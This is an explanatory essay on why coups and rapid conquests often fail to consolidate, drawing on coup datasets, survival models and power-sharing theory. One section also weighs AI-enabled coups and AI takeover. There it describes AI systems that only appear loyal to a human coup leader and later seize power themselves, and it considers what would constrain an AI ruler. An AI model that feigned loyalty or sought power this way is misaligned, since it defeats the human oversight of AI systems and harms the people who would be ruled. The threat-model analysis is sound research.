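# Why rapid seizures of power often fail to consolidate, and what this means for AI

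## What seizing power and consolidating it mean

To seize power is to take control of a state or territory quickly and outside its accepted rules, by coup, conquest or revolution. A new ruler has consolidated power when their orders take effect and rivals are unlikely to remove them. Many people have seized power without consolidating it, taking a capital in a day or a continent in a decade and losing it soon after. People who study artificial intelligence have recently become interested in this pattern because advanced AI might allow a very small group to take over a state, or might take one over itself. It is far from clear whether the difficulties that brought down earlier usurpers would also bring down such a group or an AI.

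The claim that rapid seizures of power often fail needs testing. How often they fail depends a good deal on what counts as a seizure, the date from which survival is measured, and whose survival is measured.

### Coups, autocoups and other seizures

The coup is the best-documented kind of seizure. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define it as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting chief executive. The plotters must belong to the state, so the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 was a conquest, not a coup. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 qualifies because Iranians carried it out, though they probably would not have done so without the CIA. The plotters need not be soldiers. Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because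 too little of the army would back him. Powell and Thyne argue that counting only coups by soldiers would bias the data towards successes, since civilians in government often make the first move and the army later decides whether the attempt succeeds.

Powell and Thyne removed 52 autocoups from their list of candidate coups because a sitting leader cannot unseat himself or herself. In an autocoup, a sitting leader illegitimately extends his or her own power or term. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses a narrower definition that counts only extensions of the term, and compiles a separate list of 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. The narrower definition can also change an event's date. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution in 1992, but Zhu dates the autocoup to the adoption of the 1993 constitution,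 which allowed Fujimori to run again.

That success rate is a poor guide to seizures in general, because the leader of an autocoup already has the office, the treasury and at least the formal obedience of the army. Such a leader has done much of the consolidation beforehand, while a colonel who seizes the presidential palace still has almost all of it to do.

### Never seized, seized and lost, seized and held

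On 19 August 1991 a committee that included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB declared a state of emergency in Moscow. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea and sent tanks into the streets. But they had not detained Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who stayed in the parliament building while crowds gathered outside and the troops who might have stormed it held back. The attempt collapsed within three days. The committee seems never to have seized power, because although it removed Gorbachev, it never gained the obedience of the forces it meant to rule with. Powell and Thyne also classify the attempt as a failure, because they require plotters to hold power for at least seven days.

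Napoleon's return from exile easily passes that test. He landed on the south coast of France on 1 March 1815 with about a thousand men, the regiments that Louis XVIII sent against him changed sides, and he entered Paris on 20 March without a battle. This was clearly a seizure of power, though not a coup in Powell and Thyne's sense, because Napoleon held no position in the French state. He appointed ministers and raised an army, and the administration worked for him. But the other European powers had declared him an outlaw before he reached Paris. Their armies beat him at Waterloo on 18 June, the newly elected chamber in Paris turned against him, and he abdicated on 22 June, 94 days after entering the city.

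A claim that a ruler failed to consolidate power needs a time limit, because every ruler eventually loses power or dies in office. In Libya, junior officers led by the 27-year-old Muammar Gaddafi overthrew King Idris on 1 September 1969, while the king was abroad, and met little resistance. Gaddafi survived several plots, including one in 1975 by members of his ruling council, and stayed in power until rebels with NATO air support took Tripoli in August 2011. It would be odd to call his fall after almost 42 years a failure to consolidate.

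Where to set the limit is a matter of judgement. Powell and Thyne admit that seven days is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane's test of whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but rejected it because it requires knowing what the plotters wanted. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 went on to hold elections and barred members of the military from standing. Judging them only by their months in office would wrongly class their short rule as a defeat. Zhu leaves out leaders who lasted less than about six months, to exclude caretakers. That is reasonable for comparing kinds of established ruler, but a cut-off like this would also exclude the Napoleon of 1815, who is the sort of case at issue.

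### Leaders, regimes and empires

A ruler's fall does not always end the regime. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, defines a regime as the set of formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and whose interests count in decisions. When Islamic extremists killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from the same inner circle, replaced him and the regime survived. In Iran, by contrast, the shah's fall in 1979 ended the monarchy. The clerics who replaced it were still in power in 2014, when Geddes, Wright and Frantz published their data, even though the first supreme leader had died.

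Across the autocracies in Geddes and colleagues' data, which run from 1946 to 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. They calculate that treating every change of leader as the end of a regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%, while counting only transitions to democracy overstates their survival by 100%. Someone could therefore use the same countries to argue that seized power is fragile, by counting changes of leader, or that it lasts, by counting unbroken spells of autocracy.

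Keeping territory together is different from keeping a leader or a regime in power. Alexander the Great conquered an empire in little more than a decade and still ruled it when he died in 323 BC. His generals then fought over the empire and broke it up, though the dynasty that one of them, Ptolemy, founded in Egypt lasted for nearly three centuries. Territory can also outlive a regime, as in Russia, where the tsarist order fell in 1917 and the Bolsheviks had put most of its lands back together by 1922. We can therefore learn very little about whether fast conquests hold together from how long coup leaders last, or vice versa.

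For people who worry about AI, the regime is often the unit that matters most, because much of their concern is about lock-in, a state in which an important feature of society becomes very unlikely ever to change. Lock-in continues after a dictator dies if the next one is chosen under the same rules.

### What consolidation consists of

Consolidation is usually gradual. *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation* (Cheung, 2024) argues that dictators build up personal power through a sequence of limited moves. The early moves look too minor to provoke the rest of the elite into joint action, but they weaken the elite enough to make bolder moves safer later. When Sadat, one of the paper's main examples, became president of Egypt in 1970, some American diplomats expected him to last only a few weeks. Over about six years, he weakened and then dismantled the institutions meant to keep him in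 check, largely by targeting the people in them.

Cheung is writing about personal power gained at the expense of allies, and a ruler can be secure without it. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) finds that dictators who share power through bodies such as legislatures and parties tend to last longer than dictators without such bodies. Both kinds of ruler must manage a ruling coalition, the people whose joint support the ruler needs to stay in office. The coalition may be a handful of generals or a large party apparatus, and it usually excludes most of the population.

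Researchers measure how secure rulers are with the hazard rate, which is the chance of losing power in a given period for those still in power at its start. If T is the year in which a ruler falls, the hazard in year t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

Suppose 100 people seize power and 30 of them lose it in the first year. The hazard for that year is 30%. If 7 of the remaining 70 lose power in the second year, the hazard for that year is 10%, because it counts only the people who were still in power when the year began.

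The hazard, or the yearly chance of losing power, sometimes falls because rulers are consolidating, but it can also fall for a group while no ruler in it becomes any safer. Suppose half of all new rulers are weak and have a 50% chance of losing power each year, the other half are strong and have a 5% chance, and nothing they do changes these odds. The hazard for the whole group is 27.5% in the first year and about 7% by the sixth, because nearly all the weak rulers have gone. Figures on survival after a coup mix rulers who grew stronger with rulers who were strong from the start, so a falling hazard alone doesn't show that rulers consolidated power.

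### Five limits on seized power

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) observe that no dictator is inherently secure, and they list threats from regime elites, opposition groups and the wider society. People who have just seized power face five kinds of danger.

Defection here means that a ruler's own supporters withdraw their backing or go over to a challenger. It stems from a commitment problem, in which a promise would benefit both sides but nobody believes it because nobody can enforce it later. Boix and Svolik point out that no authority stands above a dictator to make sure that allies get the share they were promised.

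Rulers also die, and those who took power by breaking the rules of succession often leave no accepted rule for choosing the next ruler. According to *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands is especially likely to cause a crisis for the regime.

Taxes, courts and food supplies depend on officials who may be unable or unwilling to do what the new ruler wants. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want when you cannot see everything they do.

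The people under the new ruler can resist with strikes, quiet non-cooperation or weapons. Svolik (2012) treats this threat from the masses as separate from the threat posed by the elites who share power with the dictator.

Finally, outside rivals may unite against a new ruler they fear, as the European powers did against Napoleon in 1815. They need time to do this, and a fast enough seizure might not give them any.

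### A human ruler with AI, and AI as the ruler

AI could be involved in a seizure of power in two ways. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) assumes AI systems far more capable than those that existed when it was published. These systems could outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and could control robots that replace soldiers. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power in pursuit of their own goals, and no human is in charge at the end.

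The two differ in alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or owners intend. Developers train a modern AI system by reinforcing the behaviour they want, rather than writing out its goals line by line. They then judge what it has learned from its further behaviour, so a system can perform well in every test and still be pursuing something else. An aligned system is not necessarily benevolent, since one perfectly aligned to a would-be dictator would help with the coup.

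The two cases can also overlap. Forethought describes a scenario in which a person stages a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and the coup succeeds for a while before the systems take power themselves. It might be some time before anyone, including the new ruler, could tell which of the two had happened.

A human ruler and an AI system would probably face different limits. A ruler who no longer needs colonels still ages, and still has to trust the AI systems and anyone with access to alter them. An AI system has no natural lifespan and may have no human allies whose loyalty it must keep. But it might exist as many copies and successive versions, whose goals could diverge through value drift, the gradual change of goals. It might also depend on human workers to run power stations and repair machines until robots could do that work. If so, it would face a version of the administrative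 problem, with workers who had little reason to want it to succeed.

In the model Boix and Svolik use, a ruler directly controls a share λ of all power in a country and needs a share κ to stay in office. When λ is smaller than κ, the ruler must recruit allies who hold the difference, κ − λ, and this dependence creates the problem of promises that aren't credible. When λ is larger than κ, the ruler can govern alone. One person's λ has nearly always been small, because one person cannot patrol a city or collect a tax. The case for taking AI-enabled coups seriously is that machines could push λ above κ.

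Even if they could, λ is a share of a total, so AI in the hands of rivals would lower it again. The model also leaves out foreign states and the ruler's aging. A λ above κ would remove the need for allies but not these other dangers. We should therefore ask whether each limit exists because rulers have had to rule through other people, or whether it would remain for a ruler who did not have to. Some limits may be a mix of both. A succession crisis, for instance, happens partly because the ruler's health fails and partly because ambitious supporters are waiting for that to happen. AI might remove the threat from supporters without preventing the ruler's decline.

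## How long seized power has lasted

About half of all coup attempts fail outright. People who call seized power fragile usually also mean that plotters who do take power tend to lose it soon. Some of the best figures on this come from Zhu, who followed 154 leaders installed by coups and 60 who extended their terms by autocoup. The coup leaders lasted an average of 6.6 years, and the autocoup leaders lasted an average of 9.4 years past the end of their lawful terms.

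For comparison, *More People, Fewer States* (2024), by Rein Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok, gives an average reign of 19 years for hereditary monarchs and 7 years for other rulers. Many of those other rulers did not seize power.

A few very long reigns raise the coup leaders' average time in office, but most left within five years. Of Zhu's 154 coup leaders, 61 were still in office after five years, 32 after ten and 19 after fifteen. About 17% of those still in office left each year over the first five years, and about 12% over the next five. That fall alone doesn't show that any individual leader had become safer. Among the autocoup leaders, 41 of 60 were still in office after five years.

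### What the thresholds leave out

Zhu's six-month cut-off excludes the quickest failures from these figures. Zhu argues that including them would exaggerate the risks coup leaders face, but leaving them out also changes the figures substantially.

Suppose ten groups of plotters each oust a president. Two of the new rulers hold on for three days, two for three months and six for seven years. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that standard, eight of the coups succeeded, and the successful rulers lasted a little over five years on average. With a six-month threshold, only six succeeded, and the average is seven years. A higher threshold therefore makes success look rarer and successful rulers look more secure.

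Zhu's figures allow a very rough estimate of the odds. If half of all attempts succeed, and about 40% of the rulers who last six months go on to last five years, then at most about one attempt in five produces a ruler who lasts five years.

Zhu also draws on Archigos, a database of political leaders compiled by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza. Between 1945 and 2015, 158 of the 308 leaders who entered office irregularly (51%) also left it irregularly, compared with 213 of the 1,472 who entered by the accepted rules (14%). These figures don't measure how long leaders stayed in power. Gaddafi, for example, entered and left irregularly but ruled for almost 42 years.

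### Whether the coup itself makes a ruler insecure

Coup leaders might fall because of how they took power, or because they tend to govern poor and violent countries where anyone would be at risk. Zhu tries to separate these explanations with Cox models, a standard tool for studying survival times. A Cox model treats each leader's hazard as a baseline h₀(t), which can rise or fall over time in any way, multiplied by a factor that depends on the leader's circumstances x₁, x₂ and so on:

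h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

The hazard ratio for the first circumstance is exp(β₁). A ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, leaders in that circumstance face twice the risk of removal that otherwise similar leaders face. Zhu counts coups, assassinations and resignations under pressure as removals, but not natural deaths or electoral defeats.

In Zhu's first model, which uses only the conditions when a leader took office, coup leaders have a hazard ratio of 1.77 for losing power, compared with leaders who came to power by regular means. In the second model, which updates the conditions over time, the ratio is 1.26 for coup leaders and 1.22 for autocoup leaders, both statistically indistinguishable from 1. Regime type matters much more: leaders of military regimes face about three times the risk of leaders of dominant-party regimes, and leaders of personalist regimes, which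 revolve around one individual, face nearly twice the risk. Zhu had expected autocoup leaders to outlast coup leaders, but concludes from the second model, the preferred one, that the way a leader took power has no independent effect on how long they keep it.

This conclusion is probably too strong. The standard error on the 1.26 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.8, so coup leaders might face no extra risk or nearly twice the risk. Controlling for regime type is also questionable, because coups often create military regimes. If those regimes are fragile, controlling for them removes part of the effect Zhu is trying to measure. The second model does suggest that a coup leader who manages to rule through an established party has much better prospects than one who rules through a junta.

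### Seizures that deter rivals

Some violent seizures seem to make a ruler safer. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, divide dictators who took power irregularly into two groups. The first overthrew the whole previous regime, by rebellion, popular uprising or a major coup. The second came to power through a reshuffle within the ruling group or some other improvised arrangement. Sudduth and Bell estimate that the first group were three to five times less likely to lose power by force. They also find that leaders who overthrew a regime were safer than those who inherited one by normal succession.

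Their explanation is that defeating the previous government shows potential challengers that the new rulers are strong, because a weak group could not have done it. Otherwise, nobody in a dictatorship can easily tell how much support the ruler has, because elections are rigged or absent and people have good reason to feign loyalty. Challengers learn little from parades or newspapers, since strong and weak rulers alike hold parades and control the press. Isabel Perón, by contrast, had not shown anyone that she could win a fight when she succeeded her husband Juan as president of Argentina in 1974. She had been his vice-president and clear chosen successor. She faced several coup attempts, and the army deposed her in less than two years.

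Sudduth and Bell add that the protection does not last long, because allegiances shift and the ruler's coalition gradually stops being the one that won the fight. It also does little against assassins, foreign powers or colleagues inside the regime. Laurent Kabila led a rebel army to power in 1997 in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An assassin later killed him, but his coalition was strong enough for his son to succeed him.

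Anyone able to overthrow a regime was probably powerful beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much of this protection comes from the display of strength and how much from the strength itself. Either way, new rulers who took power by force are not necessarily weak.

Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators purge rivals when those rivals are temporarily unable to mount a coup, since a purge is safe then, and not when a coup seems most likely. The period just after a successful coup may be such a time, so an early purge can be a sign of confidence. But dictators can misjudge the moment. Zhu recounts that when President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to dismiss General Idi Amin in 1971, Amin had enough support in the army to overthrow him.

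### Rulers who held elections and left

Some coup leaders, like the Mauritanian officers of 2005, have short tenures because they hold elections. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011) measured how long countries took after a coup to hold a competitive election, meaning one in which opposition parties were legal and the leader's own office was contested. About a quarter of the 167 coups between 1960 and 1990 led to such an election within five years, compared with 74% of the 43 coups between 1991 and 2004. In each period, the coup leader was out of power after about three-quarters of the elections. So somewhat more than half of the later coups led within five years to an election after which the coup leader was out of power. Zhu's hazard models don't count such leaders as ousted, but the average tenure of 6.6 years includes them.

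Goemans and Marinov explain the change with a model in which a coup attempt succeeds with probability α. The successful plotter can then try to rule without elections or call them. Trying to rule without elections works with probability β, and is worth 1 if it works and nothing if it fails. Calling elections leads to policies worth m to the plotter. The plotter will try to stay if β is at least m. The value of a successful coup, V, is therefore the larger of β and m, and a coup is worth attempting only if αV is at least s, the value of leaving things as they are.

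Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 0.8 and m is 0.5. The plotter would try to stay in power, and an attempt is worth 0.4. If foreign donors threaten to cut off aid to a new junta, and this lowers β to 0.4, the plotter would do better to hold elections, and an attempt is worth only 0.25. Someone who valued the status quo at 0.3 would attempt a coup in the first case but not in the second. The prospect of pressure after a coup can therefore deter attempts that the pressure could not stop once they were under way.

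The end of the Cold War plausibly lowered β in much this way. Western governments had often tolerated friendly juntas, but from 1997 American law required the president to suspend aid after a coup, and the European Union suspended aid after several coups in the 1990s. Outsiders can seldom react within the few hours a coup takes, but they can put pressure on the winner for months afterwards. When Major Daouda Malam Wanké took power in Niger in 1999, aid paid for about 80% of the state's operating budget, and he quickly assured the European Union that elections would follow. Goemans and Marinov find that countries more dependent on Western aid held elections sooner after coups, but only after the Cold War.

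These elections don't clearly support either side. Some officers wanted only to remove a bad government and then give up power. But in the model, a plotter may call elections because trying to stay would probably fail. Such a ruler has arguably failed to consolidate power, even if he leaves on good terms.

The data also end in 2004, and donors may have less influence now. The officers who took power in Mali in 2020 missed the date they had promised for elections, and the junta in Burkina Faso extended its own rule by five years in 2024. Gabon did hold a presidential election in April 2025, less than two years after its coup, but coup leader Brice Oligui Nguema won with more than 90% of the vote.

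### Whether empires that rise fast fall fast

None of these studies isolates the speed of a seizure. Taagepera, however, has tested whether speed matters for empires, by plotting their areas, measured from historical atlases, against time. Taagepera (1978) posed the question in *Size and Duration of Empires* by contrasting the empires of Napoleon and Hitler, which grew and crumbled within a few years, with those of Rome and Han China, which grew over centuries and lasted for centuries more.

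How long an empire lasted depends on when it is counted as beginning and ending. A companion paper, *Size and Duration of Empires: Growth-Decline Curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.*, excludes brief overreach by defining an empire's maximum stable size as the level with only 5% of the area under the curve of size against time above it. It measures duration from when the empire first reaches 80% of this size to when it falls back to half of it. By this measure, Egypt's New Kingdom, with a stable size of about 0.85 million square kilometres, lasted about 500 years, from around 1500 BC to around 1000 BC. The New Assyrian Empire was slightly larger but lasted about 80 years.

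Taagepera later added a measure of speed, the time an empire takes to grow from 20% to 80% of its stable size. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) reports that states that expand more slowly tend to last slightly longer. In the data up to AD 600, the median empire lasted about three times as long as it took to rise, but the ratio varied from 0.5 to 15. An empire that rose in 40 years would last about 120 years at the median ratio, but could last anywhere from 20 to 600 years within that range. The chapter *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* in *More People, Fewer States* puts the median ratio at 2.5 and again finds huge variation.

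The method may account for part of even this weak relationship. A state can have a rise time of 200 years only if it survives those 200 years. If the Mongols or the Swedes had destroyed Muscovy early on, it would appear in the data as a small state that rose and fell quickly, or not at all. The slow risers on the list have therefore already proved durable, which makes slow growth look more protective than it is.

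The Muslim conquests, which began in the 630s, are a clear exception. By Taagepera's figures, the caliphate covered 5.2 million square kilometres in 650, 11 million in 750 and 8.3 million in 800. It fell below half its peak only after 800, even though a new dynasty had overthrown the old one in 750. Alexander's conquest is harder to classify. Taagepera asks whether Alexander created an empire or merely took over the Persian one, which had been slightly larger at its peak. In 300 BC, more than two decades after his death, the Seleucid successor state still covered about three-quarters as much land as he had ruled. If we treat Alexander as having taken over an existing empire, his conquest was much less of a failure than its reputation suggests.

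Samuel Arbesman (2011) used Taagepera's data on 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that their lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability of lasting longer than t years is

P(T > t) = exp(−λt).

This is the pattern we would see if an empire's risk of collapse, λ, were the same every year, so that new empires were no more fragile than old ones. Taagepera's 1997 paper gives a median duration of 130 years, which on this model would mean a risk of about 0.5% a year. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, the data are probably not good enough to rule out changes in the underlying conditions over time. The data would probably also miss a higher risk in the first few years, because duration is counted only from when an empire is near its full size, and a conquest that collapsed almost at once may not appear in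 the atlases.

### Which seizures the record contains

More than a third of coups since 1950 took place in the ten countries with the most attempts, according to figures that Zhu cites. Rulers who seize power in such countries may fall quickly because the country is unstable, and a lawful president might have lasted no longer.

Goemans and Marinov suggest that this selection could also work the other way. They think a weak state, which is easy to seize, should also be easy to hold without elections, because its civil society is too underdeveloped to demand them. They say they know of no argument for a factor that makes power easier to take but harder to keep. Poor discipline in the army is a fairly obvious candidate, though, because it makes it easy for one colonel to seize power and then for another to overthrow him.

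We know less about how long seized power lasts in rich countries with strong institutions, because so few coups have succeeded in them. This matters for AI-enabled coups because several of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, which has never had a successful coup at the national level. Zhu finds that leaders of richer countries are less likely to lose power by force. That security might extend to a usurper, who would inherit a working state, or it might depend on the lawful institutions the usurper had just overthrown.

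People also remember some conquests more readily than others. Someone asked for examples of rapid conquest will probably think of Alexander, Napoleon and Hitler, whose empires all broke up within a few years of their peak. Taagepera complains that textbooks glorify Alexander above all the Persian rulers combined, and admits that he had never heard of some of the largest empires in history before he measured them, including those of the Tu-Chueh Turks and the Tibetans. This shows that famous cases are a poor sample, but not that empires that collapsed quickly are more likely to be famous. The Tu-Chueh empire was also conquered rapidly and shrank fast, from 5.2 million square kilometres in 550 to 3 million in 600, and few people outside the field remember it.

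## Why a ruler's supporters defect

Most dictators who lose power irregularly lose it to their own subordinates. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted the authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. In the 303 cases with a clear cause, regime insiders removed 205 leaders, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention brought down the other 16.

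These categories overlap. When crowds turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu in December 1989, the army first used force against them and then refused to continue, and he was soon arrested. Svolik treats this as a popular uprising, but it also depended on the army defecting. In other cases, insiders may have moved against a leader only because crowds were already in the streets. The count is good evidence about who removed a leader, but weaker evidence about what made the leader vulnerable.

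### Promises that nobody can enforce

The Baath party seized power in Iraq on 17 July 1968 with the help of two army officers from outside the party, Abd al-Razzaq al-Naif and Ibrahim al-Daud. Naif became prime minister and Daud became minister of defence. The Baathists had needed the two officers to take the palace, but afterwards they had good reason to fear them, and they removed both by the end of the month.

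Before a seizure, plotters need tank commanders and will promise them a share in the government. Afterwards, the new ruler controls the treasury and appointments, and can often do better by giving that share to someone less dangerous. Supporters who foresee this commitment problem have reason to keep their own troops ready and listen to other offers. The ruler also has reason to distrust them, because they have just shown that they know how to overthrow a government. A usurper is less able than a lawful president to reassure supporters by pointing to long-standing rules, because the usurper has just broken them.

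*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) distinguishes sharing spoils from sharing power. A ruler who gives a general a ministerial salary and a car has shared spoils, and can take them back next month. Giving the general command of the capital's garrison shares power, because taking it back could start a fight. This makes the ruler's promise to keep rewarding the general more believable, but the general can also use the garrison to overthrow the ruler. Meng and colleagues therefore think sharing power can either help or hurt a ruler's chances of staying in power.

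Letting a legislature or a party enforce the bargain would be less dangerous. But a ruler can ignore weak institutions, so allies don't believe a promise that rests on them. New usurpers are likely to have only weak institutions, and may have to choose between having allies who cannot trust them and giving allies the power to remove them.

### How many allies have to defect

Boix and Svolik's model shows how the danger depends on the ruler's own strength. As before, λ is the ruler's share of power and κ the share needed to stay in office. The allies hold exactly the missing κ − λ, and people outside the coalition hold the remaining 1 − κ. A challenger needs κ as well. Even with everyone outside the coalition on their side, the challenger is short by

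κ − (1 − κ) = 2κ − 1,

and has to win that much from the ruler's allies. As a fraction of the allies' power, this is

ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

Suppose that κ is 0.6. A ruler with a λ of 0.1 needs allies who hold 0.5. Outsiders hold the other 0.4, so a challenger needs another 0.2 from the ruler's allies. That is two-fifths of what the allies hold, so ρ* is 0.4. A ruler with a λ of 0.2 needs allies who hold only 0.4. The challenger still needs 0.2 from them, which is half of what they hold, so ρ* rises to 0.5. The stronger ruler therefore has fewer allies to pay and is harder to overthrow.

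When λ is 0.4, ρ* reaches 1, so the challenger would need every ally. Any further increase in λ, whether from oil money, foreign troops or AI, makes the ruler impossible to remove from within. The ruler still needs some allies until λ reaches 0.6, but those allies can no longer form a government of their own.

The calculation assumes that everyone outside the coalition will back the challenger, which is often false. If half of them back neither side, someone challenging the weaker ruler needs 0.4 from the allies, or four-fifths of them, instead of 0.2. A ruler whose opponents hate each other may therefore be much safer than λ alone suggests.

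Whether enough allies defect depends on what each expects to gain. Let b be what the ruler gives a loyal ally, θ what the challenger offers, and r the punishment for joining a rebellion that fails.

| | Rebellion fails | Rebellion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ally stays loyal | b | 0 |
| Ally rebels | θ − r | θ |

Rebels receive θ even if they lose, perhaps as a place in a movement in exile, but they suffer the punishment as well.

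If everyone knew θ, and it lay between 0 and b + r, each ally would want to rebel if enough others did and to stay loyal if they didn't, so the model could not predict which would happen. Boix and Svolik assume instead that plotters have to talk in secret, so each ally hears a slightly different version of the offer. An ally then rebels if the offer they hear is above some threshold, s*.

To find s*, consider an ally who hears an offer of exactly s* and so is indifferent. This ally has no idea whether most of the others have heard something better or worse, so any proportion of rebels from none to all seems equally likely. The chance that the proportion falls short of ρ*, and the rebellion fails, is therefore just ρ*. Staying loyal pays b if the rebellion fails and nothing if it succeeds, so it is worth ρ*b on average. Rebelling is worth s* minus a ρ* chance of the punishment, or s* − ρ*r.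 Setting the two equal gives

s* = ρ*(r + b).

Suppose a ruler's pay to allies, b, and the punishment they face, r, are both 1. The allies will rebel for any offer above 0.8 if the ruler's λ is 0.1, and for any offer above 1 if it is 0.2. If the ruler stops paying, b falls to zero and these thresholds halve, to 0.4 and 0.5. Harsher punishment can make up for lower pay, since only the sum of r and b matters.

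The allies all hear nearly the same offer, so almost none rebel when it is slightly below the threshold and almost all rebel when it is slightly above. A coalition can therefore look solid until just before it collapses, much as Louis XVIII's army did when Napoleon marched on Paris in 1815.

### What councils and parties add

Rebellion is a crude way to enforce a bargain, partly because allies often can't tell whether the ruler has broken it. In Boix and Svolik's model, the government has benefits to share in good years and none in bad ones, and only the ruler knows which kind of year it is. The allies have to threaten rebellion whenever they receive nothing, because otherwise the ruler could keep the benefits and claim the year was bad. Even an honest ruler can therefore be overthrown in a bad year.

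Suppose four years in ten are bad, and unpaid allies overthrow the ruler half the time. An honest ruler then has a 20% chance each year of losing power over a real shortage. A council that reviews the accounts would remove this risk. It would also give the ruler more reason to stay honest, because a ruler with a safer future has more to lose by cheating. If the allies' share is 40% of the benefits in a good year, a ruler without a council must value next year's benefits at least 80% as much as this year's to keep the bargain. With a council, the threshold drops to about 69%.

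But a council can only expose cheating, and the allies still have to punish it. If the ruler became so strong that a rebellion would succeed only one time in ten, the figure with a council would rise to about 92%. Many rulers would then break the bargain even though the council would expose them.

Boix and Svolik see this in the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Its formal rules hardly changed under Stalin, but after the purges of 1936–38 he personally decided who belonged to the inner group, which often met late at night and kept no records. As Stalin's health declined between 1950 and 1952 and he spent more time away from Moscow, the others began to meet without him about 40 times a year, with a clear membership and agenda.

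In China, too, according to Svolik, rules about collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, whose standing far exceeded that of their colleagues. Jiang and Hu observed the two-term limit on the presidency, but Xi Jinping had it abolished in 2018.

Mexico is a more hopeful case for the theory. It had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence. In 1929, when no single general was strong enough to take over, Plutarco Elías Calles brought the main political factions into one national party. About a quarter of the army revolted in response and lost. Within a few years the party was choosing presidents by settled rules, and coups were no longer a common way to replace them.

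Statistical evidence supports this, though it is hard to interpret. Boix and Svolik estimate that a legislature reduces a dictator's hazard of a coup about eightfold, but some of this may be because secure dictators are more willing to tolerate a legislature. They also find that dictators who came to power by coup or civil war, who often need this protection most, tend to abolish their legislatures.

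They also test whether dictators who need fewer allies are less likely to create a legislature. A ruler can control a single export product with few allies. In a country that exports only one product, the chance of creating a legislature each year is about 1 in 28, compared with about 1 in 8 in a highly diversified economy. But they find no clear effect of oil exports, although oil ought to be one of the best examples of a product a ruler can control this way.

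### Coalitions that turn on their strongest member

Boix and Svolik treat a ruler's allies as a large group of supporters, none of whom matters much individually. But a junta has only a few members, and some of them can join forces against the others.

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) analyzes which coalitions can last when nobody can make a binding promise. Each person has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, any group with more than half the power in a coalition can expel the other members, and those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Everyone would therefore prefer a smaller coalition, as long as they wouldn't be expelled from it next. A coalition is stable if every group strong enough to take it over would itself be unstable.

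Two people can almost never share power on these terms. If their powers are 4 and 5, the stronger one has more than half the total and expels the other. If there is also a third person with a power of 3, any two of them could expel the one left out. But the person with 4 will not help the person with 5 expel the weakest, because the person with 4 would be expelled next. The weaker member of every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay.

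Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. Counting juntas would be a poor test of this, because many countries have an army, a navy and an air force, and each expects a seat. By the same reasoning, if the members have nearly equal power, the next stable size is seven, because three members of a group of four, five or six could always break away and hold together.

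Suppose a fourth person with a power of 10 joins the group whose members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is now 22, so a winning group needs more than 11. The strongest person could win with any one of the others, but would then outweigh and expel that partner. Two partners would be no safer, because 10 is more than 4 and 5 combined. The other three have 12 between them, which is enough to win, and they can trust each other not to split. They therefore expel the strongest person, who can't prevent this by promising not to expel them.

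Adding a fifth person with a power of 20 changes the result again. The total is now 42, so a winning group needs more than 21. Nobody will join the new member in expelling anyone, because the new member would outweigh everyone else combined in any smaller group. The original four have a combined power of 22, enough to expel the new member, but the other three would then expel the person with 10. That person therefore refuses to take part, and all five stay together.

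A single death could upset this balance. If the person with strength 3 died, the strongest person, with 20, could expel the other three, who would have only 19 between them. If the strongest person died, the three weakest would expel the person with strength 10.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply this example to Stalin's Politburo, with Stalin as 20 and Lavrentii Beria, his longtime security chief, as 10. They compare the suicides of two senior Bolsheviks, Mikhail Tomsky in 1936 and Sergo Ordzhonikidze in 1937, to the loss of one of the weaker members, since Stalin had many other leaders executed soon afterwards.

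When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria took charge of both the police and the security service and seemed to be the most powerful man in the country. In June his colleagues had soldiers arrest him, and in December they had him shot. Even Georgii Malenkov, his closest ally, joined the plot. One explanation is that Malenkov could foresee that Beria would soon push him out and rule alone.

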